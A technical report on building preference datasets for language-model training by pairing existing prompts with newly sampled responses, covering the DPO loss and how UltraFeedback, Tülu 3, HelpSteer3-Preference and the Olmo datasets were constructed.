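# Building preference datasets from existing prompts and newly sampled model responses

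## What a preference dataset is and why old prompts get new responses

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two responses and a label marking the better one. Developers of language models use it for preference learning, a late stage of training in which the model learns from the comparison between the responses. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed four parts of this process in turn (the preference data, the learning algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts) and got their largest improvements from better preference data, up to 8% on instruction following and truthfulness. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model from the Llama 2 generation, so the exact figure is dated.

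Many developers build preference datasets by taking prompts from existing instruction collections, discarding the original responses, having current models write new ones, and ranking the results. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, the developers still used this method. They took prompts from their own finetuning data and two older collections, and generated new responses for both sides of each pair. Developers replace the existing responses because of what a preference pair has to do in training.

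### One prompt and its responses

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". A prompt is whatever the model has to respond to, either a single instruction or a conversation up to the user's latest message. A response is the model's full answer. (Papers often write "instruction" for prompt and "completion" for response.) For example, the prompt might be "Explain to a ten-year-old, in under 100 words, why the Moon has phases." One response explains that the Sun always lights half of the Moon, and that people on Earth see more or less of the lit half as the Moon goes round. Another wrongly attributes the phases to the Earth's shadow, which causes lunar eclipses. Someone labels the first response "chosen" because it is correct, and the second "rejected".

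A person can choose the better response, but for hundreds of thousands of pairs a model usually does it. A judge is a language model that reads responses and scores or compares them. A reward model, trained on earlier comparisons, takes a prompt and a response and returns only a single number for quality.

Before preference learning, a model usually goes through supervised finetuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate given responses. For SFT, the Moon prompt needs one good response, because the model will also copy any mistakes. For preference learning, it needs two responses with a real difference between them. A response that would make an SFT dataset worse can therefore still be useful in a preference dataset. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on pairs of responses from weaker models.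 Imitating the better response of each pair lowered the model's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while preference training on the same pairs raised it from 57.8 to 59.0.

The eclipse response is on-policy if it was written by the model being trained, as it was before preference training, and off-policy if any other model wrote it. Some papers use "on-policy" slightly more loosely. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also includes responses from a recent checkpoint of the model in training, and *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open training recipe, counts a pair as on-policy even if only one of its two responses comes from the trained model.

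### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

The label on a pair records only which response won. To learn from it, a training method needs some link between quality and winning, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

$$p(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $r(x,y)$ a quality score that nobody observes directly. The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_c$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any difference in score into a number between 0 and 1. Only the difference matters, so a labeller prefers the correct Moon response with a probability of 73% whether the two scores are 1 and 0 or 11 and 10. The other 27% allows for labellers who err or disagree.

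Earlier methods fitted a reward model to the labels and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the SFT model, and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. The best possible model $\pi$ under that penalty satisfies

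$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

which means that one can read the score off the two models' probabilities. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, and computing it is out of the question. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it drops out when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt. (Hence the need for both responses in a pair to answer the same prompt.) Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry model, and taking the negative logarithm, gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) for one pair:

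$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with its current weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to the whole response. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The logarithm is natural. Training lowers the average of this loss over the dataset.

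At the start the two models are identical, so both log-probability ratios are 0, the modelled preference probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that later in training the ratio is +2 for the correct Moon response and −3 for the eclipse response. The trained model is now about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to give the correct response, and about one twentieth as likely to give the eclipse response. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The modelled preference probability is then σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) ≈ 0.47. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient weights each pair in proportion to one minus that probability, so this pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38.

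Log-probability ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, although the correct response would then be less likely than it was before training. The formula also has no term for whether a response is correct about the Moon. If the chosen responses also tend to have bullet points, writing more bullet points widens the margin too. A property that predicts the label without making a response better is called a spurious feature. The loss doesn't stop the model from learning spurious features, so the builder has to guard against them when collecting the pairs.

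Length is the best-known case. The log-probability of a long response adds up over more tokens, and both people and judges tend to favour long answers anyway. The length-normalized form of the loss divides each ratio by the number of tokens in its response, $|y|$:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

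$\beta$ has to be much larger for length-normalized DPO. With 80 tokens in the correct Moon response, 40 in the eclipse response and $\beta = 5$ (the value in the final runs of *Tulu 3*), the margin is 0.125 + 0.375, which is 0.5 again. In the *Tulu 3* trials, this was the only algorithm that beat the starting SFT model, with an average of 57.3 against 55.7; plain DPO reached 55.2. The comparison is a little uneven, though, because *Tulu 3* lists six settings for the normalized form and one for plain DPO.

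### Why the old responses go

The DPO loss doesn't require responses to come from a particular source, which is an advantage of the method according to *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). So why sample new responses instead of using the existing ones?

The simplest reason is that an instruction collection usually holds one response per prompt, because people made these collections for SFT, which doesn't need a second. A builder could sample one new response and pair it with the old one, but the two would differ in far more than quality. Suppose the old Moon answer came from a 2023 chat model and the new one from a 2026 model. The new answer would probably be preferred, on this prompt and on most others, so any differences in phrasing or formatting that distinguish 2026 models would predict the label across the dataset.

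Another difficulty is that the existing answers have mixed and often undocumented origins. The prompt sources of Tülu 3 include OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote, WildChat, which records real users' conversations with chat models, and FLAN v2, a compilation of classical language-processing tasks. The answers in such a pool come from different people, models and years. Many come from models that are now outdated, and the temperature or hidden instructions behind a given answer are usually unknown. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that even finished preference datasets mostly lack detailed annotations of individual samples.

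Sampling new responses solves most of these problems. If a builder draws four responses to the Moon prompt under the same settings and records which models wrote them, the responses are comparable, and anyone who questions a difference between them can trace it to its source. The responses are also as good as current models can produce. The Tülu 3 developers kept the prompts from three existing preference datasets and regenerated the responses and labels. Models trained on the new versions did better than those trained on the originals. Because the labels changed too, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new responses. Geng and colleagues' result with weak responses is a reason not to attribute all of it to response quality.

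Fresh sampling is also the only source of on-policy responses, since no old collection contains the output of a model that did not yet exist. In Rafailov and colleagues' outline of DPO, both responses come from the reference model. For datasets from elsewhere, they proposed first training the reference model to imitate the chosen responses, which narrows the mismatch between the model and the data. *CroCo* (2026), a paper on preference tuning across languages, suggests that this mismatch makes tuning less effective. EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, from pairs that a different model, aya-3B, had generated, whereas pairs from its own samples had improved it in 10 of 14 settings.

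However, generating and labelling new responses takes money and computation. Geng and colleagues put the cost of labelling the 271,000-prompt Tülu 3 dataset with GPT-4o at about $10,000. The large models that generate the responses also use a lot of computation. When a model with 3 billion parameters wrote the chosen responses instead, data generation took about 6% of the original computation. New responses also need to be ranked, and the judge that ranks them can be biased by superficial traits, including length and formatting, according to *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026).

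Resampling also discards human-written answers. That is no great loss for the Moon prompt, but it would be for the dataset in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), where experts wrote the accepted response in 4,899 of 5,386 pairs. Replacing those responses would discard the judgment the experts were there to provide. The Tülu 3 developers generally kept answers by humans and leading models for SFT, and replaced only those from weaker models. An old answer can also be kept as a reference for the judge. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) relied on prompt sources with reference answers to assess honesty, because a judge can then check whether a response's expressed confidence fits its accuracy.

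### The five steps

1. Select prompts. The builder picks prompts from existing collections and removes those that overlap with the benchmarks. Because the responses will be new, this check can look at the prompts alone.
2. Discard the old responses. In a conversation only the last answer goes, since the earlier turns are part of the prompt.
3. Sample new responses. The builder chooses the generators (the models that write, together called the model pool), fixes the decoding settings and collects several responses to each prompt.
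4. Rank them. A judge or a reward model scores the responses, or compares them with one another.
5. Form pairs. Four responses to the Moon prompt allow six different pairs. A common rule takes the response with the highest score as chosen and a random lower-scoring one as rejected.

Decoding settings control how a model samples a response, one token at a time. Temperature rescales the token probabilities, so a low value concentrates the draws on the most likely tokens and a high value spreads them out. Top-p restricts each draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A maximum length cuts off long responses. In one experiment in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), the trained model wrote two new answers to each UltraFeedback prompt at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9, with draws also limited to the 50 most likely tokens.

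On-policy sampling fits into step 3 without special machinery. Before preference training begins, the builder generates a batch of responses from the model to be trained and mixes it with responses from other models, which avoids having to run a judge throughout training. Step 4 is sometimes skipped. Some of the common dataset types in *DCRM* (2025) automatically treat the stronger model's response as chosen, whatever it contains. Problems in early steps are hard to fix later. For example, if all four Moon responses get the astronomy right and keep to the word limit, the judge has little besides style to rank them on.

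### What kinds of evidence exist

Much of what is publicly known about building preference datasets comes from recipes, documents that describe how developers built a dataset and trained a model on it. A recipe shows that a set of choices can work together. But the model's final score is weak evidence about any single choice, because the developers changed many things at once and kept what did best on their development benchmarks.

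Curci and colleagues prove that when the same two models write all the chosen and all the rejected responses, any stylistic trait the models show at different rates becomes a predictor of the label. They assume that the models sample independently of each other. The proof doesn't establish how much the predictor harms a trained model, so they also ran experiments.

In a controlled experiment the researchers change one component and hold the others still. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, did this for labels, prompts and response pairs separately, each time training with plain DPO on 30,000 pairs. This is the best evidence for cause and effect, at least for the model and benchmarks in question. Small differences still call for caution. When the Tülu 3 developers repeated their SFT run on a 70-billion-parameter model with three random seeds, the average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6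 with no change in the data at all. (For the 8-billion-parameter model, five seeds stayed within 0.3 points.)

Djuhera and colleagues audited five released datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the model agreed with the label on only 70 to 80% of the pairs. Such an audit can reveal problems that a dataset's builders missed or didn't describe. But the reward model also makes mistakes, so when it disagrees with a label, either may be wrong.

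## How published datasets were built

Few developers of leading models publish their preference data. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) report in *Tülu 3* that, as of November 2024, no model in the top 50 of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, had released its post-training data. The documented recipes come from academic groups, the Allen Institute for AI and a few companies such as NVIDIA. Most of them reuse the prompts, the method or both from UltraFeedback, which Cui and colleagues built in 2023.

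### UltraFeedback

Before UltraFeedback, preference datasets with human labels were small or covered a single task such as summarization, and datasets with AI labels kept to narrow domains. Cui and colleagues wanted a large and varied dataset that didn't depend on human annotators. They took 63,967 prompts from six public collections:

- TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and the training set of FalseQA (questions with a false premise), both in full.
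- 10,000 random prompts from Evol-Instruct, whose instructions a model had rewritten to make them harder, and 10,000 from UltraChat, a set of model-written conversations.
- 20,000 random prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online.
- 3,000 prompts from the step-by-step reasoning part of FLAN, and ten prompts for each task in its other three parts. (Sampling by task keeps the biggest tasks from crowding out the rest.)

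For each prompt, UltraFeedback drew four different models at random from a pool of 17. Three were commercial: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Bard. Ten belonged to the Llama family, from Alpaca-7B to Llama 2 70B Chat, and the other four were MPT-30B-Chat, Falcon-40B-Instruct, StarChat and Pythia-12B. The pool deliberately included several sizes of the same model, such as Llama 2 Chat at 7B, 13B and 70B, so that the same style should appear in both better and worse responses and not predict the label. This can only have worked in part, because the GPT models still got the best ratings on every aspect, and larger models generally beat smaller ones.

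To make the responses more varied, the builders also added a "principle" to each model's system prompt, the hidden instruction that a model reads before the user's message. They wrote one principle by hand for each quality they cared about, had GPT-4 write ten more on the same pattern, and drew one at random for each response. For the Moon prompt, one model might be told to be truthful and another to be as helpful as possible.

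GPT-4 then rated each response from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Ratings from a language model can vary between requests, so the builders gave GPT-4 a description of what each score means, showed it all four responses in the same request, and asked for a reason for every score. In separate requests, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each response and gave it an overall score.

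Four responses give six possible pairs per prompt, so 63,967 prompts would give 383,802 pairs. Cui and colleagues report 340,025, or about 5.3 per prompt, probably because some responses tied. The average of four whole-number ratings between 1 and 5 can take only 17 values, so two responses to a prompt will often have the same average. If the four Moon responses average 4.5, 4.0, 4.0 and 2.75, for example, the two at 4.0 can't form a pair because neither is better, and only five pairs remain.

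To check how reliable these labels are, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of responses, 100 from UltraFeedback and the rest from three test sets. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time and with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time. Chance would give 33%, because a tie was also a possible answer. The students agreed with one another 55 to 58% of the time, so GPT-4 agreed with a student about as often as another student did.

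A more specific worry is that GPT-4 judged a pool that included its own responses. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models that learned to imitate it. The 2023 pool probably contained several such models. UltraFeedback's labels also can't be more accurate than GPT-4's judgments. The same paper notes that GPT-4 picks the better response in only 86.0% of cases on RewardBench, a test for reward models, well behind the best reward models trained on human labels.

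### One pair per prompt, and what later users removed

Many people who train on UltraFeedback use a reduced version. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) traces it to the developers of Zephyr, a chat model from 2023. They kept two of the four responses to each prompt, the highest-scoring one as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. This "binarized" version has 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

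If two responses share the top score and one is chosen, the random draw will pick the other as the rejected response one time in three, even though their scores are equal. Lambert and colleagues later fixed this by drawing the rejected response only from those with a lower average score.

The choice of score used to pick the preferred response also matters. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, the binarized version uses GPT-4's overall score, but Cui and colleagues had found some evidence against using it. They trained one reward model on the overall scores and another on the average of the four aspect ratings. The two did about equally well on three benchmarks of human preferences, but on the fourth, WebGPT, the model trained on overall scores reached 62.0% accuracy and the one trained on aspect ratings reached 65.2%. This may be because GPT-4 gave each response its overall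 score without seeing the others, so its standards could vary between responses. Lambert and colleagues used the average of the aspect ratings.

Some prompts also caused problems because they overlapped with benchmarks. Cui and colleagues searched for runs of 13 words shared with three test sets and removed 48 prompts. They did not check other benchmarks thoroughly, and they advised users to do so before training. UltraFeedback deliberately includes the questions from TruthfulQA, which is itself a benchmark, so a developer who trains on the dataset and then reports a TruthfulQA score is testing the model on questions it was trained on. Lambert and colleagues, who use TruthfulQA to evaluate their models, removed those prompts.

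They also removed the ShareGPT prompts, on the grounds that users had not agreed to have the conversations they posted released or used for training. This was the larger removal, since ShareGPT had supplied about 20,000 of the 63,967 prompts. The cleaned version has 41,635 prompts, 35% fewer than the original. ShareGPT also overlapped with evaluation data. Lambert and colleagues compared its public copy with their benchmarks and found matches for 19.2% of AlpacaEval and 19.1% of TruthfulQA.

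UltraFeedback records where each prompt came from, so any of its six prompt collections can easily be removed without first tracing each prompt back to its origin. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) lists nine source labels, with FLAN split into four, and treats each as a separate source of preference data. It also discards prompts with fewer than two valid scored responses, since these can't form a pair.

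### Tülu 3

The Tülu 3 developers adopted the UltraFeedback pipeline and updated most of its parts. They used prompts from their SFT data, prompts from the same collections that they hadn't used for SFT, and prompts from other sources, including the cleaned UltraFeedback dataset. For the UltraFeedback subset, they kept only the prompts and generated new responses.

The builders used a pool of 22 outside models. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and replaced WizardLM, which was no longer available, with open models. They added strong recent models such as Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o and kept some weak and old ones, including Falcon 7B and MPT 7B. As in UltraFeedback, four randomly drawn models responded to each prompt. For some prompts, the builders also compared a response from the SFT model they were about to train with one from an outside model, which helped in their tests.

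GPT-4o rated every response from 1 to 5 on the same four aspects as in UltraFeedback, and the response with the highest average became the chosen one. The choice of judge seems to have mattered little. When Lambert and colleagues had five different judges label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model on each set of labels, the average benchmark scores ranged only from 56.6 (with Llama 3.1 70B) to 57.3 (with GPT-4o). They picked GPT-4o mainly for convenience, price and speed. GPT-4o was also one of the 22 generators, so this dataset has the same overlap between judge and generators that critics had noticed in UltraFeedback.

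The final datasets differ for the two model sizes:

| Subset | Pairs | In the 8B mix | In the 70B mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT prompts, responses from outside models only | 96,911 | yes | yes |
| SFT prompts, one response from the SFT model | 19,444 | yes | yes |
| Older SFT prompts with added constraints | 65,530 | yes | yes |
| UltraFeedback prompts, cleaned | 41,635 | yes | yes |
| WildChat prompts already used in SFT | 17,207 | yes | yes |
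| WildChat prompts that contain constraints | 10,792 | yes | yes |
| Persona prompts with constraints | 19,890 | yes | no |
| WildChat prompts not used in SFT | 82,783 | no | yes |
| Total | 354,192 | 271,409 | 334,302 |

The largest subset in both mixes has 96,911 pairs, which combine existing SFT prompts with responses from outside models. This is the simplest form of the method this report describes. This subset and the others that take their prompts directly from the SFT data make up more than half of the 8B mix, and the model had already trained on those prompts. In a direct comparison, unused prompts performed slightly better than reused ones, but the best mix included both.

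A size cited for Tülu 3 is ambiguous unless it's clear what was counted. The total of 354,192 includes every subset that appears in either mix, and no single model trained on all of it. Lambert and colleagues also give 425,145, the number of prompts they list by source for preference training before the final selection.

Three of the subsets are meant to teach the model to follow constraints that a program can check, such as the Moon prompt's request for an answer in under 100 words. For the largest of the three, the builders took instructions from an older SFT collection, added a constraint such as a word limit, and ran the result through the normal pipeline. For WildChat, they used GPT-4 to find prompts in which users had already set constraints.

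The persona pairs start from prompts that GPT-4o wrote while playing various characters. Each prompt already had a response that met its constraints. The builders asked GPT-4o to relax one constraint, so "under 100 words" might become "under 200 words". A 150-word response to the relaxed prompt would break the original limit, so it can serve as the rejected response to the original prompt. The existing response, which the standard method would have discarded, becomes the chosen one. The pair needs no judge because the two prompts determine which response is better.

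A response labeled "chosen" may still fail to follow its prompt. Lambert and colleagues built a further set of more than 66,000 pairs from instructions with added constraints, using the response GPT-4o rated best of four as the chosen one. They then ran a program to test whether each chosen response met its constraints. Only about 26,000 passed, so roughly six in ten broke a constraint. Restricting the data to the 26,000 improved the relevant benchmark by only one point and slightly lowered the overall average, so the final mix uses the unverified version.

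### HelpSteer3-Preference and the limits that licences set

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used existing prompts and newly sampled responses, and had people rank the responses. They took general and science prompts from WildChat, and programming and non-English prompts from ShareGPT. They balanced the WildChat prompts by topic and complexity, and the ShareGPT prompts by language. For each prompt, they sampled two responses, each from a different model in a pool of 17.

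Between three and five annotators compared each pair on a six-point scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could also mark both responses as invalid. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science prompts and work experience as software engineers to judge code. They were allowed to search the internet but not to use language models.

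The builders kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped a pair if even those were more than two points apart, or if anyone had called both responses invalid. Then they averaged the three ratings and rounded. This left 40,476 samples: 18,638 general, 8,857 code, 8,063 multilingual and 4,918 science. Some are ties, which the builders released with the rest but left out when they trained reward models. The filtering makes the remaining labels consistent, but it also removes prompts on which qualified people strongly disagree, and those might be prompts where preferences really do differ.

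The pool of 17 models is as large as UltraFeedback's, but Wang and colleagues wanted a dataset that companies could use commercially, so they used only models whose terms permit this. The pool includes models from NVIDIA, Google, Mistral, Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, but no GPT, Llama or Qwen models, all of which are in the Tülu 3 pool. Two of the Mistral models, Codestral 22B and Mistral Large 2, were available only because a contract with Mistral allowed NVIDIA to release their responses under a permissive licence.

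Terms of use can apply to the labels as well. UltraFeedback has the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. But GPT-4 wrote its ratings, and Wang and colleagues warn that OpenAI's terms can restrict some commercial uses of GPT-4-annotated data. A builder who wants to avoid such restrictions has to check the terms for the prompts, the generators and the judge as well as the finished dataset's licence.

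Many prompts in HelpSteer3-Preference are conversations, and the earlier answers in those from ShareGPT or WildChat came from ChatGPT. Most builders keep these answers and replace only the last one. Wang and colleagues replaced all of them with responses from their own pool, so that no ChatGPT text remained even in the context. However, the user's later messages were replies to the original answers. If a user wrote "make your second example shorter" and the new answer has only one example, the conversation no longer makes sense. This could affect a fair share of the data, since the average conversation has 3.5 turns of context.

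Builders also disagree about what the licences permit. Lambert and colleagues rejected ShareGPT as legally questionable and avoided HelpSteer2, the predecessor of this dataset, because its prompts came from ShareGPT. Wang and colleagues used ShareGPT, which they list under a licence that waives all rights. Both descriptions may be accurate, since someone can upload conversations under a licence that the people in them never agreed to.

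### OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, which built Tülu 3, reused the recipe for its own family of language models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) again sampled responses from a pool of outside models and from the SFT versions of the model in training, and had a language model judge them. It kept 13 of the 22 outside models in the Tülu 3 pool, dropping the three Llama models, the three InternLM models, Falcon 7B, and the largest and smallest Qwen2.5 models. Licences might explain some of these removals, but if OpenAI's terms are a concern, they can't explain all of them, because GPT-4o stayed in the pool.

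UltraFeedback was still among the prompt sources, in a "cleaned" version with 60,816 prompts. The Tülu 3 version, also called cleaned, has only 41,635. If each prompt counts once, the larger version must still contain most of the ShareGPT prompts, since UltraFeedback has fewer than 44,000 prompts without them. The two versions were evidently cleaned differently, so a reader can't tell from the label "cleaned" whether a model was trained on ShareGPT prompts.

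The developers changed the method for Olmo 3. One branch of the family, Olmo 3 Think, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Further SFT on reasoning by Qwen3 32B, one of the few strong models whose full reasoning is public, made Olmo 3 Think worse. *Olmo 3* explains that the Tülu 3 pipeline was also hard to use, because it needs a varied pool of generators and few models with open reasoning existed.

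The developers of Dolci Think DPO followed the approach of Geng and colleagues, whose results with weak responses appear in the previous section. For every prompt, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B, about one fiftieth the size, wrote the rejected one. No judge evaluated the responses, because the larger model writes the better response often enough that the developers could always take its response as chosen. Dolci Think DPO is therefore single-pair data, in which one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones.

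The dataset's 200,000 prompts come mostly from existing collections. WildChat supplied 40,701, UltraFeedback 32,778 and FLAN 19,660, with smaller numbers from mathematics, code, science and safety collections. The developers first tested different prompt mixes using responses without long chains of reasoning, because experiments with long reasoning cost far more. They then generated reasoning responses for the three best mixes and kept the mix that worked best. This saves a lot of money, but it assumes that a prompt mix that suits short answers will also suit long reasoning.

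Only the chosen response in each pair was filtered. The filter removed unwanted topics and passages in which the model identified itself as another company's product, since a model trained on such passages might introduce itself as Qwen. The rejected responses were left unfiltered because a flaw there may even give the model something useful to avoid. As a result, mentions of Qwen, for instance, can appear only in rejected responses, so they also predict the label. This is probably harmless here, or even welcome.

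Preference training raised the smaller Olmo 3 Think model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 57.6 to 62.7. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable constraints, fell from 77.9 to 75.9.

The other branch, Olmo 3 Instruct, answers without long reasoning, so many more models could serve as generators. The developers kept both approaches, starting with pairs from a strong and a weak model and adding pairs from an improved version of the pipeline with a GPT judge. They report that the two kinds complemented each other. They also added 10,000 prompts with synthetic multi-turn conversations, a format UltraFeedback lacked. They had noticed that preference data tends to make models wordy, so they adjusted the data to reduce the advantage of long responses.

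### Does the practice continue in 2026?

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reuses the UltraFeedback prompts and samples new responses to them from a pool of models. Its new element is selecting response pairs through active learning, in which an algorithm picks the examples worth labeling, so the judge doesn't have to rate every response.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) combines two of the recipes above in one of its experiments. The researchers took the Tülu 3 prompts, some of which had already been used in UltraFeedback. As in Olmo 3, they had Qwen3 32B write the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. They then trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on the resulting pairs. In October 2026, Curci and colleagues used the preference mix for the smallest OLMo 2 model as the baseline in their study of single-pair data.

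Some researchers still use the old responses. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence*, from March 2026, uses the binarized UltraFeedback with its original responses, which models such as Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B generated in 2023. This is defensible in a study that compares training methods, since every method gets the same data and the results are comparable with earlier work, but it would be a strange choice for training the best possible model.

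All of this concerns open models and mostly small ones. It is no evidence about what the largest commercial developers do.

### The recipes side by side

The table compares the four datasets whose construction is documented in most detail. OLMo 2 resembles Tülu 3, with the smaller pool.

| | UltraFeedback | Tülu 3, 8B mix | HelpSteer3-Preference | Dolci Think DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described by | Cui and colleagues | Lambert and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | *Olmo 3* |
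| Prompt sources | six public collections | SFT data, WildChat, cleaned UltraFeedback, prompts with constraints | WildChat, ShareGPT | SFT data, UltraFeedback, DaringAnteater |
| Generators | 17 | 22, plus the SFT model | 17, all usable commercially | 2 |
| Responses per prompt | 4 | 4 for most subsets | 2 | 2 |
| Ranking | GPT-4, four aspects | GPT-4o, four aspects | 3 to 5 people | none; the larger model's response is chosen |
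| Size | 63,967 prompts, 340,025 pairs | 271,409 pairs | 40,476 pairs, including ties | 200,000 pairs |
| Temperature and top-p | not stated with the sampling step | not stated with the sampling step | not stated with the sampling step | not stated with the sampling step |

The missing decoding settings (last row) are an obstacle to repeating the work. Someone could look up the 17 or 22 models and send them the same prompts, but the new responses may be more or less varied than the originals.

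The table also doesn't show which differences between the columns are improvements. Lambert and colleagues report that DPO on their best mix beat DPO on UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8B model and 3.3 points for the 70B model. They suspect that the larger model gained more because most of the generators in UltraFeedback were weaker than the 70B model was before training. That is plausible, but the new mix also has more than four times as many pairs as the binarized UltraFeedback, a different judge, responses from the SFT model and a large set of prompts with constraints. The developers had also selected it because it scored well on their development benchmarks. Any of these could account for the gains.

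## What theory says about pairing responses from different models

Two theoretical results bear on whether a single pair of generators without a judge, as in Dolci Think DPO, can replace a judged pool like that of Tülu 3. Geng and colleagues proved, for a simple kind of classifier, that the difference between two weak models can improve a stronger one. Curci and colleagues proved that style predicts the label in single-pair data, which is a reason to keep the judged pool. Both results can hold for the same dataset.

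### Learning from the difference between two weak teachers

The proof by Geng and colleagues concerns logistic regression, where a model is a vector. An input $x$ consists of $d$ independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The right answer is 1 if the dot product of $x$ with a hidden vector $\theta^*$ is positive, and 0 otherwise. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and $\theta^*$. A model at 36° is right 80% of the time, and a model at 90° is right 50% of the time, the same as random guessing.

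Two teacher models generate the responses used to train a student model. For each input, the stronger teacher's answer is labeled chosen and the weaker teacher's rejected, even when only the weaker teacher is right. The stronger teacher has to be more accurate on average, but both teachers may be worse than the student.

The loss is $-(\log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x))$, a stripped-down relative of the DPO loss with no reference model. Each pair moves the student in proportion to $(y_c - y_r)\,x$, so nothing happens when the teachers agree. On average over all inputs, the student moves in the direction

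$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the stronger and the weaker teacher. Write $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of their angles with $\theta^*$. The part of $v$ that points along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the stronger teacher really is stronger. This holds even if both cosines are negative. Each teacher would then be wrong more often than right, and imitating either would mislead the student, yet the difference between them would still point toward the truth.

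The rest of $v$ consists of the teachers' errors. These do the most damage when they point the same way as the student's own errors, because training then amplifies mistakes that the student already makes. Write $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ for the parts of the three models' unit-length vectors that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$, and $\alpha_0$ for the student's cosine. Training helps at first if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle e_0,\, e_c - e_r \rangle > 0$$

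The first term is the useful signal, and the second measures how closely the teachers' errors align with the student's. In high dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so for random teachers the second term is close to zero. In an example from Geng and colleagues, the student has 80% accuracy and the teachers have 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student.

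The geometry also shows how large the improvement can be. The three cosines in this example are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, so the useful part of $v$ is 0.28. If the three models' errors are mutually perpendicular, $v$ has a length of 1.28 and is mostly error. Used alone as a classifier, it would be correct only 57% of the time, less often than either teacher. Adding a little of it lifts the student from 80% to 80.2% at best. Adding slightly more than twice that amount cancels the gain, and a student that trained indefinitely would fall to 57%. This is why the theorem prescribes a limited training length, which the paper calls a "sweet spot". The geometry explains how weak pairs can point in the right direction, but it doesn't explain gains of several points.

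The assumption of random teachers is also doubtful for language models, which learn from overlapping data and probably share many mistakes. Errors that both teachers make largely cancel when one subtracts the weaker teacher from the stronger, but errors that the student shares with only the stronger teacher can make training harmful. In the example above, a correlation of just over 0.25 between the stronger teacher's errors and the student's would make training harmful from the first step.

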